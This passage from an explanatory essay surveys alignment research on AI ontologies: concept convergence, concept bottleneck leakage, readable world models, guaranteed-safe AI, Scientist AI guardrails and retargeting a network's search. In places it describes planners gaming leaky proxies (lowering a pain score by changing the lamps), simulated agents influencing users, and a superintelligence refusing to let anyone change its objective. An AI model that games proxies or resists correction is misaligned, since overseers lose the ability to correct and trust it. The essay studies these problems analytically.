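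Both runs used the same network, so this result shows that the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder, not that different networks have different concepts. One run might find a feature for dogs, while another finds separate features for puppies and working dogs. Paulo and Belrose treat the features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the network uses. For ontology identification, failing to find a concept in one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

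Networks can also differ between runs in ways that don't affect their outputs. A network can rotate its internal variables, as in the example of the room's temperature and brightness, or stretch them, and undo the change in its last step. Stretching can greatly change the distances between inputs inside the network. Shi and colleagues studied this in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standard for agreeing on distances, however much data the networks had. With the penalty, runs agreed reliably once each had about 4,000 examples. The data were equally informative in both cases, so the agreement came from the training recipe. Most developers use similar recipes, which could also explain part of the convergence among real networks.

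### Good predictions without Newton's laws

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues published *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which tests whether accurate prediction leads a network to the concepts a scientist would use. They trained a network on simulated orbits of planets, and it learned to predict the planets' positions well. Newtonian mechanics explains such orbits with a force proportional to

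m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of examples of the force itself. It predicted the forces badly, although a network that already used masses, distances and forces to predict orbits should have needed few examples to do this well. The researchers also searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions, and found laws that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network apparently relied on patterns specific to each sample.

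In a similar test with the board game Othello, networks tended to treat two positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were arranged differently. This is enough for the networks' training task of predicting the next legal move, but it loses information that a player needs.

The orbit network's predictions match those of Newtonian mechanics, but the network did not learn the concept of force. Human data can't explain this failure, because the orbits came from a simulation. Two facts weaken the result as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, so someone who only wants to predict positions has little need for the concept of force. Huh and colleagues also expect convergence among networks that perform many tasks, and this network performed only one. Still,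 the experiment shows that a network can forecast well without containing the variable that designers want to use in an objective.

### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games, so it offers a rare test of whether a network can develop concepts that match ours without human data. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that simple probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations, such as which side has more valuable pieces. The rules of chess and the aim of winning were apparently enough to produce these concepts.

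Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked by searching its activations for directions that distinguished the plans it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept only the directions that they could teach to a weaker version of the network through examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying the moves.

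This is evidence of shared concepts that come from the rules of chess. It also suggests that a concept new to people can still be translated for them. But four players are a small sample, and they may have learned to imitate AlphaZero's style without learning exactly its concepts. Translation is also easier in chess than in most domains, because the players and the program start with the same board, pieces and objective, and only the concepts in between have to be translated. There is no similar agreement about what makes a human life go well.

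### Agreement under attack

People and image classifiers agree about most ordinary photographs. An *adversarial image* is a photograph that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Such images matter because a planner that maximises a learned concept also searches for inputs that score well, including ones that people would reject.

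Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that these errors can arise from patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict what a photograph shows. They altered images so that a classifier would, for example, label a dog as a cat, and they used the classifier's labels for the altered images. Many of these labels looked wrong to people, but a new classifier trained on the altered images and their labels still recognised unaltered images far better than chance. A network's category can therefore match a person's on ordinary images while depending partly on patterns that people do not use.

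In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to bring a classifier's categories closer to human ones. People see objects at many distances and in slightly different positions, so the researchers gave the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and combined predictions from several of its layers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the method reportedly classified about 72 percent of images altered to fool it correctly, without training on such images. When the researchers changed a picture to make the network more confident that it showed a particular object, the changes began to look like that object to people. This seemed to be good evidence that the network's concepts had become more human.

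Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues found that the defence had mostly made it harder for standard attacks to find changes that would fool the network. Attacks designed for this defence removed most of the robustness. The result weakens the exception in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* for classifiers that handle several image scales. It also shows that pictures that look right to people do not establish that a network shares the human concept.

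Training on attacked images works better. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images in 2024 and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent with larger models and more data. From a small test, they estimated that people would also level off near 90 percent, because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer clearly shows the original object. Part of the gap between 74 and 100 percent is therefore a fault in the benchmark. The rest comes from mistakes that the classifier makes and people don't, even on tiny pictures with only ten categories.

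### Whether the measurements cover values

Most of the comparisons with positive results rely on human data, and the studies with other sources are narrower.

| Evidence | Kind of agreement | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues | Geometry, mostly coarse between vision and language | Human photographs and captions |
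| Shi and colleagues | Geometry, sensitive to the method of comparison | Human photographs and text, and in part the training recipe |
| *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* | Detailed geometry | Human text |
| *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* | Geometry | Physics, through data that people prepared |
| Sparse autoencoders | Partial agreement between lists of features | One network, analysed twice |
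| Orbit prediction | Behaviour without the expected concept | Simulated physics |
| AlphaZero | Concepts, some of them new to people | The rules of chess |
| Image classifiers | Behaviour, which often fails under attack | Photographs with human labels |

None of these studies tests whether networks and people share a concept such as harm, consent or fairness. Comparisons between pictures and captions are poorly suited to testing this because photographs rarely show whether anyone consented. Text encoders do represent passages about consent, but finding the right passage among 8,192 doesn't require two encoders to agree on exactly what counts as consent. Modeling matter doesn't require such concepts, and the rules of chess define success in the game. The nearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a language model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general,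 but those models also learned from human text.

A direct test could use pairs of cases that differ only in a fact relevant to values, such as two descriptions of the same operation, one with the patient's consent and one without. Researchers could check whether networks with very different training separate the cases as people do, then search for new cases where the networks' classifications differ from people's. The search would matter most, because image classifiers also appeared to share human categories before anyone searched for exceptions.

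## Building a world model from concepts people can read

Designers can make a system use human concepts from the start instead of depending on what a network happens to learn. AIXI-atomic and Cyc relied on concepts that people wrote entirely by hand. In newer designs, people choose only the names of some variables, or the language in which a machine writes its model, and training on data fills in the rest.

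### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* is a network that has to pass its information through variables that people named. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the network into two functions. The function g turns an input x, such as a knee x-ray, into scores for concepts like "bone spur" and "narrow joint space". The function f takes only those scores as input and predicts the target y, such as the severity of arthritis, so the prediction is f(g(x)). An ordinary network may or may not divide this way, but here the designers impose the division.

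Every training example carries labels for the concepts as well as for the target. In joint training, the network minimises

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), summed over all the concepts j,

where L_Y is the error on the target, L_C is the error on a concept, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. Designers can also train g alone and then train f on its output, or train f on the true concept labels.

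Koh and colleagues tested these methods on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts.

| Training method | Birds misidentified | Typical error in grading knees |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| f and g together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| g alone, then f on g's output | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| f on the true concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |

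The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on birds but did not hurt performance on knees, probably because the list of knee concepts was more complete. Radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list is unlikely to have left out much.

In these experiments, building concepts in also led to fewer errors than looking for them afterwards. Linear probes on the standard network got 9.3 percent of the bird attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got 3.1 to 3.4 percent wrong. People can also correct a bottleneck model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score, and the prediction changes with it. Such corrections raised accuracy well above that of a standard network.

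### Information that leaks through the names

A concept's score can carry more information than the concept's name describes, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a network gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for every crow and 0.93 for every raven. Both scores indicate black wings, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that scores for the concepts "4" and "5" helped a network tell odd digits from even ones, although the data contained no fours or fives. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes data sets designed so that the concepts carried no information about the target. A network that used continuous concept scores still classified the examples accurately. Rounding each score to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 0.5, which is chance.

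High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network reasons with the concepts on its list. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) makes this precise for a network that represents each image as d numbers. If a linear rule can separate the classes using those numbers, a linear rule can very probably still separate them using scores for random, meaningless concepts instead, provided the number of concepts is at least proportional to d. Splitting the decision into m smaller decisions, each with its own concepts, multiplies the number of concepts required by m.

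Leakage can be measured by comparing a predicted concept ĉᵢ with the true concept cᵢ. According to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the leakage about a target y is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the target. If the true label "black wings" provides 0.5 bits about the species, the predicted score provides 0.9 bits, and the total uncertainty about the species is 4 bits, the leakage is (0.9 − 0.5)/4, or 0.1. A similar formula compares pairs of concepts.

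*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, from one training run of each.

| Design | Leakage about the target | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model, with a list of numbers for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck, with a distribution for each concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

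The richer representations in the second and third rows leak roughly twice as much information about the target as the standard bottleneck. The energy-based design leaks almost none because it predicts the target from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the network uses its concepts to predict the target.

Some researchers try to remove leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains models with a penalty for carrying extra information, and their accuracy rises steadily as people correct more of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. A network that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will either do badly or encode the missing information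 in another concept. A list C is complete only if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the target Y once the concepts are known.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting the network use information beyond the named concepts, but also training it to predict well when people set all of those concepts themselves. He calls the result *benign* leakage. He grants that leakage may make corrections unreliable when conditions change and may help a network learn misleading shortcuts, though he regards shortcuts as a general weakness of neural networks.

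His argument is reasonable for a diagnostic tool whose users want accurate answers and the ability to correct them. It is less convincing for a planner with an objective U(Z). If the score for "in pain" also depends on the lighting in the ward, the planner can lower the score by changing the lamps. A designer can avoid this by requiring strict concepts, but then the list of concepts must include everything the planner needs to know.

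### Counting complexity in a readable language

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, independent alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues for working on the ontology first. He claims that people could align an AI if they could read and edit its world model, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. They could find the variable for what they want, discard everything except the world model, and train or write a new planner around it. He also expects the world model to be the easiest part to read, because many other parts of the AI have to use it, so its concepts should have a consistent format.

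Ruthenis acknowledges evidence against this from language models. When researchers changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in one model, it wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when writing about Rome. The model apparently didn't store its information about Rome in one place.

In September 2025 Ruthenis proposed building a readable world model directly. His *Research Agenda* describes a model with no planner attached, which people would consult like a textbook. It might contain enough science to explain, for example, how neural networks work or how to enhance human intelligence.

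The method compresses a large body of data by searching for the shortest program that reproduces it, with length measured in a language people already read, such as Python. Short programs define a repeated pattern once and then refer to it by name. Suppose a pattern takes 200 bits to describe and occurs 1,000 times. Writing it out each time takes 200,000 bits, but defining it once and using a 10-bit name takes 200 + 10,000 = 10,200 bits. The definition works like a concept, and later definitions can build on it. Ruthenis expects the resulting hierarchy to match the structure of the world, for much the same reasons that Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to share natural latents.

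This is also Ruthenis's answer to ontology shifts. The best concepts for describing the universe may be ones nobody has thought of, in which case the program has to define them. Every symbol of a Python definition counts against the program, so it should introduce the new concepts by the shortest available route from familiar ones. An opaque neural network would make a long definition because each of its parameters adds to the length. A reader could pick any unfamiliar term, trace its definition back to plain Python, and then work forwards in small steps. Ruthenis compares the work to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

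Critics point out that symbolic AI has failed before. He replies that earlier systems searched for a good symbolic structure by moving from one symbolic structure to another, which is slow. He requires only the final output to be symbolic, so the search could work in some other way, perhaps with neural networks.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a short program will be readable. The shortest program might reuse the same fragment of code for unrelated purposes, and Ruthenis expects some trouble of this kind. No general procedure can find the shortest program either, so any real search can only approximate it. His argument against opaque definitions is about the shortest program, and doesn't show that the first good approximation a search finds will be free of them.

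Ruthenis divides the work into three subproblems.

| Subproblem | Example | Status in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning an abstraction from the parts that make it up | Getting from a person's cells to the person | Well-developed theory that looks tractable to him |
| Recognising an abstraction when it appears in different data, which he calls "truesight" | A newspaper's front page describes different events each day | A conceptual picture, not yet formal |
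| Sorting raw data into samples of the same thing | Finding all the passages that concern one kind of event | Preliminary ideas only |

The last subproblem exists because the other two depend on each other. Learning an abstraction requires many samples of it, which can't be recognised without a library of abstractions. Ruthenis optimistically estimated that the whole project would take three to five years.

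### Whether a world model needs an agent

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, doubts that anyone can build a good world model without building in an agent. There is no limit to what one could learn about the world. Someone could study wrinkled wool shirts forever, looking for theorems in the wrinkles or testing whether a sheep's diet affects its wool. Byrnes thinks only a system with goals has a reason to study one thing instead of another.

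Ruthenis answers that people can choose the data, and that a world model doesn't have to work out every combination in advance. People can imagine a triangular light bulb when they need to, without having stored the idea beforehand. If using the model requires an agent, the human operator can be that agent. This reply is fair, but it means the operator's interests help determine which concepts the model contains. Condensation has the same feature, because it starts from a list of questions somebody wants answered.

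Another reader objected that data about the world is full of agents, so a model that predicts it well has to simulate them, and a simulated agent might try to influence the people who use the model. Ruthenis takes this seriously, and one of his remedies is to leave agents out of the data and model only physics or biology. That might be enough for designing medicines, but the model would have no variables for consent, promises or disappointment. The safest version of the project would leave out the concepts that an objective about people needs most.

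Ruthenis cites the human mind as proof that readable world models are possible, because people can inspect and combine their own concepts. A critic replied that people can't read most of what they know. Fluent speakers follow grammar rules they can't state, and experienced scientists often can't explain how they judge which projects are promising. The critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that insisting on a readable world model would set a system back by about four generations of language models.

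### Guessing the structure of the world

Wentworth, who is sympathetic to the search for natural concepts, doubts that designers can choose a readable structure and then train a network to fit it. In *Why not just train for interpretability*, he compares such designers to someone who draws a map of New York without looking at the city. If the map is wrong, adjusting it without looking won't help. Decision trees, for example, seem readable, and in the 2000s researchers combined many of them into "random forests". These performed poorly by today's standards, and people still couldn't see at a glance what the parts represented. Wentworth thinks designers learn little from a failed guess beyond the fact that it failed.

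A researcher who had trained networks to have few connections replied in the comments that rough guesses can help. Assuming that few features are active at once doesn't determine the right concepts, but it produces features easier to understand than single neurons. Also assuming that few features interact simplified things further. However, useful levels of sparsity made training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The researcher thought better engineering could reduce this gap a lot, though probably not to zero.

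Another commenter had spent months making a model of bacterial DNA more readable, hoping to find one neuron for each of two known 22-letter patterns. Instead, the network had groups of neurons that each responded to a single position in the patterns. The concepts were there in a sense, but the network did not need a single variable for each. This supports Wentworth's view that people have to look to find out what the structure is.

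His objection applies less to Ruthenis, who fixes the language but leaves the concepts open. A comment on *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* suggests another way to avoid limiting what a model can express. Designers could divide a world model into parts in a way that keeps a concept such as "strawberry" identifiable after the model changes. Nobody in these exchanges gives a procedure for doing this.

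### Programs for unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that come without instructions. The player sees coloured pixels and has to work out what the objects are, what each action does, and what counts as winning. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses these games to test a system in which the language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes the world model as a Python program.

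The program extracts objects from the pixels and predicts the result of each action and the reward. The system checks the program against every step of the game so far and repairs it whenever a prediction is wrong. The system also keeps notes in English about ideas too vague to program, such as a hypothesis that some colour matters.

The system keeps a running count of what happens to each type of object, which helps it notice when its ontology lacks something. For a given type, action and context, let C(e) be the number of times effect e followed, n the total number of observations, and m the number of possible effects. The estimated probability of e is

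q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n),

and the uncertainty is the entropy of q divided by its largest possible value, log m.

Suppose the player pushes doors ten times, and five open while five stay shut. Both probabilities are 6/12, so the uncertainty is 1, the maximum. The games are deterministic, so mixed results mean the program doesn't account for some difference between the cases. If the system separates the pushes made with a key from those made without one, each group has five identical results. The probabilities become 6/7 and 1/7, and the uncertainty falls to 0.59. This drop is a reason for the system to add "holding a key" to its ontology, an option AIXI-atomic didn't have.

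Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5 percent on a measure that compares its efficiency with human players'. With the full system, it scored 78.4 percent and finished 20 of the 25 public games. Without the counts, it scored 58.2 percent and finished only 12, mostly because it never discovered mechanisms it needed.

Courtis and colleagues also compared ways of organising the program. The version that had to attach every rule to a type of object, or to a relation between types, predicted new situations worst, because many effects involve several objects without belonging to any one of them, and early mistakes about types were hard to correct. The best version described the world in terms of objects but allowed rules that covered several objects jointly. This agrees with Wentworth's warning about structures that merely look tidy.

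In one game, the objective took little work to specify once the ontology was right. Clicking a square changes its colour, and nearby symbols show which colour each square should have. The system writes the goal, that every square's colour equals its required colour, in one line of code. Nearly all the work went into discovering the concepts of squares, symbols and "required colour".

But the games are an easy case. They are discrete and deterministic, and each has a definite goal that the environment rewards. A program that fits everything observed so far may still be wrong about objects the player hasn't touched. The programs are also readable partly because of a language model that learned from human writing, so they don't show that compression alone would produce readable concepts.

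### A model, a specification and a proof

In 2024 David Dalrymple, who is known as davidad, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others. They propose to combine a world model with a *safety specification*, a formal statement of outcomes that must not occur in the terms of that model. A third component, the verifier, checks a proof that the AI's behaviour satisfies the specification. If M is the world model, π is the AI's policy and S is the specification, the verifier has to establish something like

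P(S holds | M, π) ≥ 1 − ε

for a very small ε. The Safeguarded AI programme, which davidad designed for the British research agency ARIA, began in 2024 with £59 million to develop tools for this approach.

Building a world model from concepts people can read suits an AI that helps run an electricity grid. The model contains generators, power lines and demand. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz and the current in every line to stay below its limit. Engineers already know these variables and can measure them, and they can write down the limits without a theory of human values.

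To protect people from a powerful AI in general, davidad relies on what he calls the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, people can find a set of understandable features of the world's future, each with a value of zero or less, such that humanity very probably survives if they are all close to zero. It must also be feasible to bring them all to zero with high probability, using technology that science can provide.

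He illustrates the idea with music. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. For a sound level L, the feature could be f = min(0, 80 − L), which penalizes sound above 80 decibels but doesn't measure the music's quality. At 75 decibels f is 0, and at 95 it is −15.

Under this hypothesis, many more specifications would be acceptable than if designers had to capture human values. Let Q be the property that the specification guarantees. Q must rule out killing everyone, but it can require much less than everything people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky's worry about omitting a single component of human values is less serious here, because designers ask the AI only to avoid catastrophe and perhaps to do a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water.

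Davidad's main candidate for Q uses boundaries. In a probabilistic model, a *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. Once the blanket's state is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. A person's skin and senses are a rough example. A rule against crossing such boundaries would forbid violence and pandemics without requiring a definition of a good life.

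Davidad notes that the rule would also stop the AI from curing cancer, because a tumour lies inside the boundary. It would treat a surgeon like an attacker unless it had an exception for consent. It could also fail to block manipulation, because a manipulative message reaches a person through the eyes and ears like any other message. Davidad intends the specification to give people time to find a better solution, and relying on it for decades would be riskier.

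### Whether anyone can specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible. Let O be the truth about which situations are harmful and I the information in a specification. The central theorem is

I(O; I) < H(O),

which means that the specification always provides less information about harm than there is to know. The only proof is a sketch. It reasons that O is external to the specification and must therefore contain something that the specification lacks.

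That step doesn't follow. The sound level in a room is external to a rule about decibels, yet if harm meant exceeding 80 decibels, the rule would capture it exactly. The theorem therefore requires the assumption that harm isn't like this. Young supports that assumption with an example from medical triage, in which a hospital can treat one patient with severe injuries or five with moderate ones. Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle which choice does less harm, because people disagree about how to compare the two. This is a convincing reason to expect disagreement at the margins, but the paper's more general claims about ambiguous concepts are conjectures.

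Even a valid proof would leave the deontic sufficiency hypothesis standing, because the hypothesis doesn't need a complete specification. Young proposes to measure alignment by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), with higher values for better systems. Suppose that 1 percent of an AI's possible plans are catastrophic, so H(O) is 0.081 bits, and compare two specifications:

| Specification | Plans it forbids | Catastrophic plans it permits | Ratio |
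|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10%, including every catastrophic plan | None | 0.42 |
| Precise | 0.9%, all of them catastrophic | One in ten | 0.86 |

The precise specification scores better on this measure, but it permits some catastrophes, and a planner that searches hard could find one. People would want the cautious specification for preventing disasters. (The figures are invented.) Davidad has to show that a cautious specification can rule out every catastrophe and still permit enough useful plans.

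Young makes a better objection to this, which is that robots could follow every rule and still cause psychological harm. If the designers never thought of psychological harm, the rules don't cover it, and a proof that the robot follows the rules doesn't show that it will avoid causing such harm. Even a specification cautious enough to forbid too much can miss a danger that its vocabulary leaves out.

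### Which part is the hardest

Researchers disagree about what makes guaranteed safety difficult. Young thinks it is the specification. Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, said it is the world model. He argued that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody can model things like the human body, or measure their initial state, accurately enough for the proof to guarantee what happens in reality.

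A simple calculation supports Dickson. Suppose a verifier proves that the specification fails with a probability of at most one in a million according to the model. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important, and the proof guarantees nothing in that case, the best overall guarantee is

0.99 · 0.000001 + 0.01 · 1 ≈ 0.01,

or about one in a hundred. Improving the proof would make almost no difference.

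The answer also depends on the task. For the electricity grid, the specification is easy and most of the uncertainty is about the model. For a rule about manipulation, people would still have to decide which kinds of influence count, even if they had an excellent model of the brain. The specification also depends on the model, because it can use only the variables the model provides.

### A scientist without goals

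Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025, and Bengio founded a nonprofit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. The system would have no goals in the world. It would form theories that explain the data and answer questions by weighing them, much as Hibbard's agent infers a model before it calculates utility. It could also act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | action, theory), summed over the theories,

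and blocking any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.9 gives an action a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, while a rival with a weight of 0.1 gives it 20 percent. The estimate is 0.0009 + 0.02, or about 2.1 percent. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 percent would block the action, even though the leading theory considers it safe.

This approach uses uncertainty about how the world works, and designers don't have to commit to a single ontology. But the formula still includes "harm." Designers have to either define harm within each theory or trust that the system's concept of harm matches theirs, and trusting the system brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

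### Helpers with an ant's ontology

All these designs give people a vocabulary they understand for directing the AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what this would be like if the AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He imagines humans who serve ants faithfully and write short memoirs about it. He assumes that the ants can get whatever kind of alignment they choose, and that it works.

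| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build bridges and kill anteaters | They develop no science, and a disease destroys many colonies |
| 2 | Anything that satisfies their urge to kill anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| 3 | Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify the fungus behind the disease and do nothing about it |
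| 4 | Study freely and inform the ants | They report food and predators but can't explain infection |
| 5 | Take only actions that ants can recognise | They lead sick ants away but may not make an antifungal drug |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They guard the ants from laboratories on other planets, and the ants can never leave Earth |
| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans argues over theories of what that is |

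The fourth memoir comments on Scientist AI. A system that only answers questions is limited by what its users can ask and understand. The fifth memoir comes closest to describing a fixed, readable ontology. In it, the humans know what is killing the ants and how to stop it, but the ants have no concept that covers the cure.

The seventh memoir removes the limit, and the ants lose their control. To have preferences about travelling near the speed of light, ants would have to be so different that it is unclear whether the preferences would still be theirs. Conitzer suspects the council would end up relying on its own ideas of what is good for ants.

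The ants' losses are a stronger objection to some proposals than to others. Davidad wants a specification that prevents disaster for a limited time, so missing out on most of what an AI could offer may be acceptable. A general enough concept can also cover dangers nobody has imagined. If the ants had been able to state the rule "let nothing alien grow inside an ant", it would have covered the fungus, even though no ant knew what a fungus was. But they would have needed another concept to permit the antifungal drug.

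Ruthenis's project depends on people, unlike the ants, being able to learn a new ontology through a series of short steps. Conitzer finds it plausible that language, culture and help from AI will let people understand much more than they do now. But he doubts that anyone can be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding, and he cites quantum physics, which people still don't understand intuitively after a century of work.

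## From having a concept to pursuing it

Conitzer lets his ants assume that whatever alignment they choose will work, but people who build AI can't assume this. Even if an AI's world model had a variable that matched the human concept of a patient's consent to treatment, and people had located that variable, they would still have to make the AI respect consent. A con artist, for example, understands consent well and uses that understanding to obtain it by deceit.

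Researchers divide the remaining work into *outer alignment*, which is choosing an objective that would be good to pursue, and *inner alignment*, which is getting a trained system to pursue the chosen objective.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth proposes to solve inner alignment by editing the network directly. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he assumes that a capable network develops a general-purpose planning process, which takes a goal as input and searches for ways to achieve it. In symbols, the network computes

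plan = Search(M, G),

where M is its world model and G is whatever goal training happened to leave there. People would use interpretability tools to find the search process and the concept they want the system to pursue. They would then overwrite G with that concept and leave everything else alone. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search".

If this works, specifying the ontology first pays off handsomely, because the objective becomes little more than a pointer to a variable in Z. But it works only if several things are true:

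- The network has a concept of the target, or people can compose one from the concepts it has. Wentworth expects that they will usually have to compose it, and he guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express in this way than "human values".
- The network plans by searching, and the search has a goal input that people can find and set.
- That input governs what the system does, and no other part of the network contains goals of its own.
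- People set the input early in training and keep resetting it, so the system never becomes capable while pursuing something else.
- The target stays correct when the system optimises hard for it and when the system revises its ontology.

Wentworth doubts the last condition enough that he would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, where he thinks a slightly wrong target would be fatal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) questions the first condition. Even if some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a network's representation of a human concept may be very fuzzy, because its training task never required a sharper one.

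### Whether there is a search to retarget

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the assumption about search in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, in which case most of its skill lies in which plans it generates. Suppose a system trained to raise profits generates ten plans for raising profits. If people then tell it to pick the safest plan, they get the safest of those ten, none of which was designed for safety.

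Wentworth replied that a planner can generate good heuristics for any goal by temporarily ignoring constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide whichever exit is the goal. He also pointed out that within a couple of years, one of his colleagues had to build a prototype office, settle neighbours' complaints about a party and ship books abroad by Christmas, so something in the colleague's mind accepts new goals.

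Shah answered that something else in the mind must then be choosing those goals. Wentworth proposed replacing only the top-level goal, the "outermost call", and letting the search keep setting its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a network could work like this but still expected real systems to rely mostly on habits tuned to their training.

Another participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Its search would work for any objective, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are specific to winning. Retargeting it to keep as many pawns as possible would mean replacing most of what makes it strong. A retargeted AI could therefore have exactly the right objective and still lose to rivals that kept their original one. Others thought that general-purpose systems would lose less efficiency, and that a moderate loss would be tolerable if developers retargeted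 all the relevant systems.

Experiments on small networks support parts of the proposal. In 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. They found a few channels that track the cheese's position, and could often draw the mouse to a different place by editing those channels. But the cheese had always been near the top right corner during training, and the mouse also tended to head for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The channels were therefore a kind of goal input, but not the only influence on where the mouse went.

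In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, running it without the program's usual external search. In positions with a single clearly best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy. The network evidently looks ahead to win at chess, but this doesn't show that it could be given another goal.

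People routinely give large language models new goals through written instructions. This resembles what Wentworth describes, but nobody has shown that an instruction fills an internal goal input that controls everything else the model does.

### Aiming at anything at all

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, has long held that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at any objective at all, and that choosing the objective is the smaller part. Many readers took him to mean that an AI has a slot for its goal and that the difficulty is getting the right goal into it. He later explained that he expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of partly conflicting mechanisms, with no such slot. Their eventual behaviour would depend on how they resolve these conflicts as they reflect.

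He does think that a superintelligence would end up organised around a particular objective, but that by then it would not let anyone change that objective. On this view, retargeting can work only if there is a period after the network becomes organised around an objective and before it would prevent anyone from changing it.

Soares uses the diamond maximizer to draw attention to this difficulty. Christiano attacked a different justification for the problem. Researchers often respond to the problem with a training scheme that might make an AI care somewhat about diamonds in some situations. Soares thinks this tells us little about how to build a system that pursues only diamonds.

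A discussion of his view gives an example of what "sorting out the conflicts" could involve. Suppose an AI sets out to make watery stuff, then learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or its heavier form, deuterium. Two parts of the system might each favour one kind and keep undoing the other's work. Or the system might conclude that only heavy water counts, or divide its resources 90 to 10 between the two kinds. Soares's claim implies that the conflict is unlikely to last, since both parts gain from a settlement, but that settlement may not be the one the system's designers would have chosen.

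Whether training can make a system pursue a chosen goal is partly an empirical question, and researchers disagree about which evidence to use. Pessimists often cite evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, considers a person's upbringing a better comparison, because developers choose an AI's training experiences much as an upbringing provides a child's experiences. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not get rid of them after becoming very powerful.

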